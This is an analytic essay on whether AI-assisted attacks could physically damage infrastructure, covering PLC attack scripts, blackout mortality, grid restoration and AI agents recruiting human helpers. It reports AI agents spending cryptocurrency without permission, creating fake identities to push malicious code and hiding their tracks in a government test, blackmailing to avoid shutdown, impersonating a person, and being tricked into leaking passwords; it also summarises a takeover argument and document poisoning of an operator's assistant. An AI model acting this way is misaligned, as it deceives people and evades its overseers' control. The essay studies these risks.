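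On 19 August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers, a family of PLCs used in American water, energy, chemical and food plants, among others. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes the scripts, which pose as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The targets include controllers that run safety functions, and an attacker who got into one might be able to disable an interlock that exists only in software.

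The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The attackers reached controllers, which the one in Monterrey did not, but they are not known to have broken anything.

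According to the agencies, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. This is their judgement, not a measurement, but it agrees with what Dragos saw. The controllers most at risk were, as usual, those exposed to the internet with outdated software or weak passwords. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. His company sells products for that purpose, but he is probably right, since the attackers who disrupted American water systems in July found many such paths.

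### Faster entry, slower learning

AI has made it faster to find equipment on a network, recognise it, look up its weaknesses, and write and repair attack programs. People still chose the objectives in all of these cases. They also approved the risky steps at Booz Allen, supplied the target information at Frenos, and got Claude past its dead ends at Forescout.

How much this matters depends on which part of the attacker's work gets faster. The earlier example with 700 sites assumed that entering a site takes one hour and learning a design takes 2,000 hours. The table adds two hypothetical speed-ups, one for entering sites and one for learning designs.

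| Assumption | 700 sites with the same equipment | 700 different plants |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2,700 hours | 1,400,700 hours |
| Entry four times faster | 2,175 hours | 1,400,175 hours |
| Learning ten times faster | 900 hours | 140,700 hours |

Faster entry saves about a fifth of the work when the sites are identical and almost nothing when they all differ. Most of the speedup measured in the tests came from faster entry. This speedup therefore helps attackers mainly against the shops and small waterworks that were already easy targets, and does little to make one-of-a-kind plants easier to attack.

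Faster learning would be a much bigger change. At Forescout's rate of $63 an hour, 140,700 hours of AI work would cost about $9 million, or less than $13,000 per plant, which many states and some criminal groups could afford. This assumes the AI wouldn't need the expert help that Forescout's researchers gave it, and the tests provide no evidence that AI would make it ten times faster to learn what would damage a plant. The results with the robotic arm and the WAGO controller suggest that AI can learn a documented product fairly quickly, with varying amounts of help, but they don't show that it can work out how a thousand such products behave together in a refinery.

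### Why a moved arm is not a wrecked plant

None of the laboratory tests destroyed equipment. Booz Allen's agent moved the robotic arm in a controlled way, roughly as the arm's maker intended. A motor and an arm are also poor stand-ins for a boiler or a high-pressure pipeline, which relief valves and other mechanical devices would help protect.

Trial and error worked well for the models in the laboratory, but it would be less useful for wrecking a plant. A model loses a few minutes if it edits the wrong display, whereas a wrong guess about how to damage a compressor would often trip an interlock, stop the plant and bring engineers to the control room. They might disconnect the network before the model could guess again.

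An intruder could instead watch quietly for months. Thomas told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience", and Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that AI agents can already analyse large volumes of data without necessarily triggering alerts. But from the sensor readings of a plant in normal operation, an AI would learn much less about the conditions that would break the plant than about how it usually runs. To learn about those conditions, it would need design documents, a good simulation or records of past accidents. Some of these may be on the company's office network, the part of the system that AI models have become best at getting through.

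The tests don't show whether AI could destroy a complex plant. A model with an accurate simulation of the plant might do well, and success with a robotic arm in a laboratory is little evidence either way. The tests are better evidence that AI could interrupt operations at a weakly protected plant, which takes much less knowledge.

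## How people restore service, and when they cannot

If an intruder only stops a plant, the harm depends on how quickly somebody restarts it. The fourth premise of the argument for limits is that people do this before losses grow. A simple model helps to test it:

harm = people affected × duration × harm per person per day

Each day of a blackout harms more people than the one before, as supplies run out. On the first evening, there is still water in the towers, diesel in the hospital generators and food in the cupboards.

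### Six hours and two weeks without power

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates how many people would have died without the blackout, based on daily death records from 2010 to 2024 and allowing for temperature, holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic. In Spain, 167 more people than predicted died on that day and the next two, though any figure from 28 to 300 is reasonably compatible with the data. There was no clear excess in Portugal.

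Spain's own mortality monitoring gives a similar figure with even more uncertainty. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimate 147 excess deaths, with an interval from −35 to 330. Officials in the two countries had confirmed only eight deaths, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Over the whole week, the excess in Spain was no longer clear, possibly because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway.

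About 45 million people live in mainland Spain, so 167 deaths in a ten-hour blackout is roughly 9 deaths per million people per day without power. Suppose that a city of one million loses its electricity and that the rate starts at 10. A six-hour blackout would then kill two or three people:

1,000,000 people × 0.25 days × 10 deaths per million people per day = 2.5 deaths

Two weeks is 56 times as long, but the number of deaths could grow much more than that.

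| Outage in a city of one million | Deaths per million people per day | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 10 | 2.5 |
| Two weeks, with supplies from outside | 10 throughout | 140 |
| Two weeks, with no help | 10 for two days, 30 for five days, 100 for seven days | 870 |

The rates of 30 and 100 are guesses, because there is no good peacetime record of a large city that had neither power nor help for two weeks. People also leave areas that lose power. In 1998 the centre of Auckland, New Zealand, lost its main power supply for about five weeks after four cables failed, and most of the people who worked there went elsewhere. This is only possible if nearby areas still have electricity, so people could not do it in a nationwide blackout.

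### Manual operation in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The attackers also tried to slow the repair by wiping computers and disabling communication devices at substations. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) adds that thousands of fake calls kept customers from reporting the outage to one company.

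Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a security training institute. This worked because the attackers had opened the breakers without damaging them, and because a person at a substation could still operate them. SANS warns that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

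If each customer represents 2.5 people, the model predicts between one and two deaths from a six-hour outage of this size, too few to show up in any statistics. SANS and E-ISAC also rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a very small share of the country's consumers. But the companies were still running under constraints two months later, when the US government published its account.

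The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro did something similar for longer. In March 2019 ransomware hit 22,000 of its computers at 170 sites, the BBC reported. The company refused to pay, restored its data from backups and switched production lines to manual control. A smelter can't wait for its computers to be restored, because the metal in its cells solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours. At some plants, retired workers returned to help run them manually. A week after the attack, the extruded-aluminium division was back to 70 to 80 per cent of normal output, although its building-products unit was almost at a standstill. The attack cost the company at least £45 million.

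Norsk Hydro could do this because enough people remembered how the lines worked without computers. After another twenty years of automation, many companies will have no retirees with that knowledge to call on.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already installed it. A computer that crashes whenever it starts usually can't download a repair, so in most cases somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on computers that had crashed as well.

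If each repair took 15 minutes, all the repairs took about 2.1 million hours, a week's work for 53,000 people. That many people were available because the computers belonged to many thousands of organisations, most of which had their own technicians or contractors. CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July.

This is encouraging for the fourth premise, because one flaw disabled millions of machines at once and people still repaired nearly all of them within a week. But the fault stayed the same while they worked, so once CrowdStrike had published instructions, every technician could follow them, and a repaired computer stayed repaired. An intruder still in the network could have caused a new fault every day.

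### How operators restart a dead grid

A power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and controls as it starts. If the whole grid has lost power, operators can get this electricity from a neighbouring grid that is still running. Otherwise they need a black start, which begins at a station that can start on its own using batteries or a small diesel generator. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because they need little power to start.

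The station energises a line to a second station, which can then start too. Operators connect customers in small blocks because supply and demand have to match almost exactly at every moment. If they add too many customers at once, the patch of live grid, which engineers call an island, collapses and they have to start again. Before joining two islands, they have to match their frequencies and make their voltages rise and fall in step.

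The Iberian operators used both methods after the blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found no single cause for the blackout. Voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected one after another, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and cut off more than 50 million people. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish transmission grid, says power from France brought the first substation back at 12.43, ten minutes after the collapse. Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and later received power from Spain, according to the ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

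Power Peak Digest reports that by 15.30 Spain had eight isolated sections of its grid running. But attempts to restart power plants without outside electricity, called black starts, failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Portugal's grid was complete again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. By seven, supply met 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand.

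Two conditions made this possible. Protective devices had disconnected the power stations, apparently before the high voltage could do much damage, so crews didn't have to wait for new equipment. France and Morocco also still had electricity. The failed black starts suggest that recovery would have taken much longer if the neighbouring countries had also lost power.

Texas has only weak links to other grids, and in February 2021 it came within five minutes of a complete collapse during a winter storm. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the 13 generators Texas relied on for a black start had problems during the storm. If the grid had collapsed, the cold that caused the emergency would also have hindered the restart.

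The Iberian case also shows a weakness of manual operation. Spain had shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected just before the collapse, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automatic control. That makes a collapse less likely, but depending on how the controls are designed, it may also make the reactors reachable by software.

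### Large transformers

Crews can close an open breaker in a minute, but a burnt-out transformer can take months or years to replace. Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, can weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2012 that delivery took 5 to 16 months. By 2025 the average wait was about 128 weeks (29 months), according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

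If an attack destroyed enough transformers, the outage in the model would last months instead of hours. But losing a few need not cause a blackout. In 2013 gunmen shot at a substation in Metcalf, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted the power, customers in Silicon Valley kept their supply, and the substation was working again after 27 days. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component, and utilities keep some spares and can lend them to one another.

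An AI system would also have to damage the transformers through software, which nobody has publicly done to a large one. It is possible in principle, as the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-tonne diesel generator in a 2007 test using only commands to its switchgear. But transformers have their own protective relays, and an attacker would have to defeat these at many substations to cause a shortage of spares. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third here, because people can restore service quickly as long as equipment remains hard to break from a distance.

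Shortages of smaller devices can also delay recovery. The communication devices that the attackers disabled in Ukraine were beyond repair, and SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to work out how many spares they would need. A thousand identical devices are much easier to buy than one transformer, but perhaps not when every other utility in the country is ordering them at the same time.

### When repairs can't keep up

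The time needed to repair many sites depends on how many people can do the work:

time to repair all sites = number of sites × hours per site / number of crews

Suppose an attack through a shared flaw stops a thousand small waterworks, and each takes eight hours to repair. If every waterworks has an operator who can do the repair, all of them are running again by the end of the day. If only 50 specialists in the country can do it, each has 20 waterworks to repair, which takes 20 eight-hour days. If each waterworks serves a town of 2,000, two million people would wait ten days on average for repairs, and a water tower typically holds about one day's supply.

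How quickly service returns depends less on the number of damaged sites than on whether they share repair crews. The CrowdStrike repair went quickly because people who could do it were spread as widely as the damage. Small waterworks often depend on an outside contractor for their controllers, and one contractor may serve dozens of towns. If they had people who knew how, those towns could run their pumps by hand while they waited for the contractor, as some did after the attacks of July 2026.

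In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that each of the AI incidents he considers plausible would do far less damage than a national catastrophe, but that enough of them could do very large damage in total. That total would be roughly the sum of the separate damages if the incidents came one at a time, and higher if they came together, because the repairs would need the same crews and spare parts.

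Repeated attacks are a further problem, because the intruder may get back in after the repair. The share of time without service would then be

share of time without service = repair time / (repair time + time until the next successful attack)

If crews need six hours to restore a plant and the intruder needs 18 hours to stop it again, the plant is down a quarter of the time. An AI system that never slept and worked on many plants at once could shorten the 18 hours. The simplest defence is to disconnect the plant from the network and operate it by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did, so that the intruder can no longer send it commands. The plant then runs less efficiently and needs more staff, but disconnecting it can end the cycle within a day.

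Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since October 2022, often hitting the same sites after crews had repaired them. This has been a much harsher test than any cyberattack so far. Ukrainians have lived through long rolling blackouts, but the grid as a whole has kept working, with help from abroad that included transformers and electricity imports.

### Repair crews who depend on what they are repairing

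People restarting a grid have to talk to one another while telephones are failing for lack of power. In Spain and Portugal, the transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some local distributors and power stations failed, which Power Magazine lists among the things that slowed recovery. The investigators recommend at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks. In the Ukrainian attack, the intruders had also scheduled some servers' backup power supplies to switch off.

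Facebook had a clearer example of this problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours. Engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because their remote access depended on it, and many of their internal tools had stopped working. When the company sent people to the data centres, its security measures against intruders slowed them down.

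Two systems can also depend on each other. In Texas in 2021, many power stations burned natural gas, and some of the equipment that produced and moved the gas ran on electricity. When the grid operator ordered power cuts to prevent a collapse, utilities unknowingly cut power to some of this equipment. Less gas reached the power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. Utilities can avoid this by registering gas facilities as essential customers, but they have to know about the dependence beforehand.

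AI may add another dependence of this kind. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An intruder corrupts the documents the assistant consults, so the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action to staff who are short of time. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, and it isn't clear whether the operator or the vendor should fix it. Engineers who had always relied on the assistant might be less likely than experienced ones to notice the mistake, and they would have little time to check during a blackout.

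The obvious way to prepare for a blackout is to practice restoring power. After the Iberian blackout, the investigators recommended that power stations carry out realistic black-start tests at least every three years and that grid operators, distributors and major grid users train together. These drills are expensive because they take equipment out of normal service, and the money will seem wasted if a utility never has a blackout.

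### Deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico

Longer outages provide a check on the death rate in the city example. At its worst, the Texas emergency of February 2021 left about 4.5 million homes and businesses without power in freezing weather. The state health department examined death records and attributed 246 deaths to the storm, including 161 from cold exposure and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the worst week with the number expected from earlier years and estimated 702 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). The state's method misses, for example, people with heart disease whose death certificates don't mention the storm. BuzzFeed's method includes them, but also counts people the cold would have killed even with the power on.

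Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. The government's first death toll was 64. Kishore and colleagues, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2018, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households, which reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year. From this they estimated 4,645 excess deaths across the island, with a wide uncertainty interval of 793 to 8,498 because the sample included so few deaths. A George Washington University team used official death records up to February 2018, adjusted for people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths, a figure the government adopted.

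The table converts these estimates into deaths per million people per day without power. The Texas rate assumes, based on a University of Houston survey, that 18 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours. The Puerto Rico rate uses a population of 3.3 million and the 84 days that the average household went without electricity, as found by Kishore and colleagues.

| Outage and estimate | Excess or attributed deaths | Deaths per million people per day without power |
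|---|---|---|
| Spain 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | 167 (28 to 300) | 9 |
| Texas 2021, state health department | 246 | 8 |
| Texas 2021, BuzzFeed News | 702 (426 to 978) | 22 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, George Washington University | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | 11 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 17 |

The rates are surprisingly close for three such different events, but this is partly luck, because Spain had mild weather and the Texan and Puerto Rican figures include deaths from the storms themselves. Konstantinoudis and Riou also cite a study that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25 per cent rise in non-accidental deaths, about ten times the relative increase in Spain.

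Puerto Rico's death rate was not much higher than Spain's, even though its outage lasted hundreds of times longer. This is some evidence that the death rate doesn't have to climb steeply as an outage goes on. But ships and aircraft brought fuel, food, water and generators from the mainland throughout, so Puerto Rico resembles the row of the city table for a city that gets supplies from outside. Even with this help, about one islander in a thousand died.

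### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware attacks on hospitals show what happens when computers fail but the power stays on. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of these attacks in the United States to the claims records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent.

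The result is more convincing because it concerns patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Ambulances can take new patients elsewhere during an attack, which changes who arrives, but these patients had been admitted before anyone knew about it. In their analysis of patient numbers, Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, which reduces the risk that hospitals prone to attacks were different to begin with. The exact figure is still uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported before peer review, gave a rise of about 20 to 35 per cent.

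About three in a hundred Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and about four in a hundred do during a ransomware attack. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate, made before the study was published, that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. In that period, 163 of 4,531 American acute care hospitals were attacked, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Together, these figures imply roughly one Medicare death for every three hospitals attacked.

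If all 4,531 hospitals were attacked on the same day, the same ratio would give about 1,200 to 1,900 deaths among Medicare patients. The ratio is more likely to be too low than too high, because a stroke patient can go to the next hospital only if that hospital is working. It might be too high because the hospitals that were actually attacked had higher revenues than average and so were probably larger.

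The evidence from other countries is mixed. The WannaCry ransomware hit many English hospitals in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 per cent fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though such deaths are a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, however, found an association between WannaCry's impact and a higher hospital mortality index that year. This was a side result, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems that raised mortality.

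Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies but could not combine them into one estimate because the studies measured different things. They cite 170 incidents of harm and one confirmed death after a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. They also found social media reports of electronic door systems that kept staff from reaching patients. Staff could open such doors with a physical key if the hospital had kept one.

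### The claim that 90 per cent would die

Writers on blackouts sometimes claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. The figure goes back to a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee on 10 July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel in which an electromagnetic pulse destroys the country's electronics and most of the population dies within a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on such attacks, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range, since a rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the country's population at the time.

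Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, and others later repeated the 90 per cent figure in testimony and articles, often as if it were the commission's finding. But Graham had only roughly guessed how many people the land could feed without modern technology, and had not modelled how many would die in a year, which also depends on food stocks, imports, repairs and government rationing.

In the model, a year without power at 10 deaths per million people per day would kill about 1.2 million of 330 million Americans, or 0.4 per cent. For 90 per cent to die, as claimed, the rate would have to average about 6,300 per million per day, some 600 times what researchers have found in real outages. The estimate of 1.2 million is almost certainly too low for a nationwide outage, because Puerto Rico got help from a mainland that had electricity. If water treatment, food transport and fuel supply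 all failed for months and nothing replaced them, millions could die. The evidence doesn't allow a precise estimate between 0.4 and 90 per cent.

The claim also assumes that nobody restores even part of the grid for a year. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to an unpublished federal analysis, losing nine critical substations on a hot summer day could black out the whole country. A related memo said that the grid could stay down for 18 months if saboteurs also destroyed a transformer factory. Even then, engineers would have thousands of undamaged power stations and could build separate local grids around them to supply rationed power to water pumps, hospitals and refineries. To prevent this, an attacker would have to keep wrecking equipment across the country for months while millions of people tried to repair it.

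## People who act for the software

To keep wrecking equipment for months, an attacker would need people on the ground as well as access to networks. Many smaller jobs also need people, such as carrying a radio transmitter to a crane, fitting an autonomy kit to an old roller, driving a fuel truck to a hijacked bulldozer or turning a physical switch that blocks remote commands. A person can do these jobs for the software, and this is the main objection to the first two premises of the argument for limits, that software can reach few dangerous machines and that a hijacked machine soon stops.

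### Karnofsky's answer

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried even though none of them could touch anything here, because they could still earn money, operate robots remotely and recruit allies.

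Karnofsky's estimate of how many AI copies could exist draws on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and no copy would have to be cleverer than a skilled human.

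The argument is strongest for the early stages, when the helpers would mostly be acting legally. An AI could ask its first allies to rent servers and buy a building. The building would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could win allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge.

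He assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to defeat humanity and work together, and he calls his account of how they might do it speculative. But damaging one city would take far fewer copies and helpers than defeating humanity, so the objection could hold for a city even if his conclusion is wrong. Whether the objection holds depends on how reliably software can get people to act by paying, deceiving, persuading or threatening them.

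### Errands for pay

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, place and price, post tasks and pay people to do them. By the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The article adds that the agent usually works for a company or developer.

The tasks have mostly been trivial. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an advertisement for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding up signs in public became the typical job. In *RentAHuman*, a page run by its investor Y Combinator, the company describes more practical uses, such as filming household chores to train robots, picking up supplies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat.

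The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a journalist who offered his services to AI agents for two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He also tried to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and then the flyers weren't ready.

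Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of these. The median pay was $25 per worker, and people could do more than 90 per cent of the tasks remotely. Even by the higher of the paper's two counts, workers had filled only 295 of 12,049 places, or 2.4 per cent. The site was two weeks old, so this is weak evidence of how well it works now.

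Rogue software would need money before it could pay people to run errands. At $25 each, 400 small errands would cost $10,000. Mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave an AI agent called Cass a payment card, email and social media accounts for about two weeks. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass set up an online shop without instructions but sold nothing. When Fry's team asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs and failed to get past the checks that websites use to block bots.

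An agent might also steal the money. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed cryptocurrency for a task, searched 362 wallet addresses derived from publicly known recovery phrases, and spent funds from one without permission. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that OpenAI discovered this only in September. The coins belonged to a test network and had no monetary value, which was one of the model's reasons for using them. The case is therefore weak evidence that the model would have stolen real money, but better evidence that an agent may spend funds without permission.

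So agents can hire people for small errands when an owner supplies the account and the money. None of these cases shows an agent secretly paying people to help it damage anything.

### Fake identities in a government test

The clearest case of deception comes from a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

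In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Any change had to be approved by a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to other people. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

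Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and set it a very hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, but the same behaviour occurred in runs without this error. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

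The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions took place in a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This isn't a good estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The people involved were also better prepared than most, since maintainers routinely review strangers' code, while couriers don't usually inspect parcels. The agent was also seeking something that an expert could recognise as dangerous, and a physical errand might reveal much less.

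An AI may be able to trick people into acting for it without recruiting them. Fry's team asked Cass to report a pothole in London, and it filed a complaint with an address it had found, then wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with her name. Councils, fuel suppliers and repair firms already send people out in response to messages. If an order appeared to come from a regular customer, the driver would see it as routine work.

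### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, were randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The expert persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

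| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

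The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones.

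In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence above the control group's, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Much of this difference came from donors giving larger amounts. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. That share is more relevant to recruiting helpers, because a task such as carrying a box depends on whether a person agrees to do it at all.

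This is strong evidence that AI can change opinions and move small sums of money in a text conversation. It is much weaker evidence that AI can get people to take part in something harmful, where they would risk far more than a few pence. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, unlike the people Cass contacted after Fry's team told it that they would erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline and pitched the mugs to the Science Museum, but nobody bought one.

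The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. That would be a problem for a plan that needed somebody's loyalty for a year, though an AI could keep talking to the person throughout.

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows that a chatbot can encourage somebody who already has a violent plan. In December 2021 he told a Replika companion chatbot that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook wrongly says Buckingham Palace). Krook reports that the judge counted the chatbot's encouragement among the reasons for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and had the plan before he told the chatbot about it, so this is not a case of software recruiting a willing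 stranger.

### Threats

An AI that threatens people needs leverage over them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, models handled a fictional company's email and learnt that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and no real person received a threat. The experiment shows that a model can write threats under pressure, but it did not test whether anyone would obey them.

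People sometimes give in to extortion, as ransomware shows, though Norsk Hydro did not. But threats give victims a strong reason to go to the police, so they are a poor way to recruit hundreds of helpers, each blackmailed over a different secret. They might work on a few well-placed people, such as the political leaders and company heads Karnofsky has in mind. A frightened control-room operator could be more useful for causing physical damage than many couriers.

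### Every helper is a possible witness

Suppose that each helper has the same small chance *p* of becoming suspicious and telling somebody who can act on it. With *n* helpers who decide independently,

chance that nobody reports = (1 − p)^n

If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of speaking up, ten helpers would all stay quiet 82 per cent of the time, but a hundred would do so only 13 per cent of the time. The AI's plan might fail more often than these figures suggest, because one worker who posts a warning online can alert all the others. It might also survive a report, because police may not take a vague account of a strange errand seriously.

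Large physical projects need many people. In Caterpillar's example, a D11 bulldozer needs 856 hours of maintenance and repair a year. At that rate, a thousand of them would need about 480 full-time mechanics, even if each job took only one mechanic. An AI could perhaps guide unskilled workers through the repairs by earpiece, but they would still see what the bulldozers were doing to the town. A helper might fill a tank before anyone knew that something was wrong, but few people would keep servicing bulldozers that were knocking down houses. The objection to the second premise is therefore weakest for large projects like this one.

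Suppliers also check their customers. European law requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Firms that hire out heavy machines usually want proof of identity and insurance. These checks work better on purchases that look odd than on ordinary ones, such as Heemeyer's purchase of a used bulldozer.

An agent that manages helpers can also be tricked into revealing sensitive information. Fry's team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George. Fry then wrote to Cass as George from another phone number, claiming that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and posted them on a public website. A more capable model would probably be harder to fool, but the police could try the same trick by posing as helpers.

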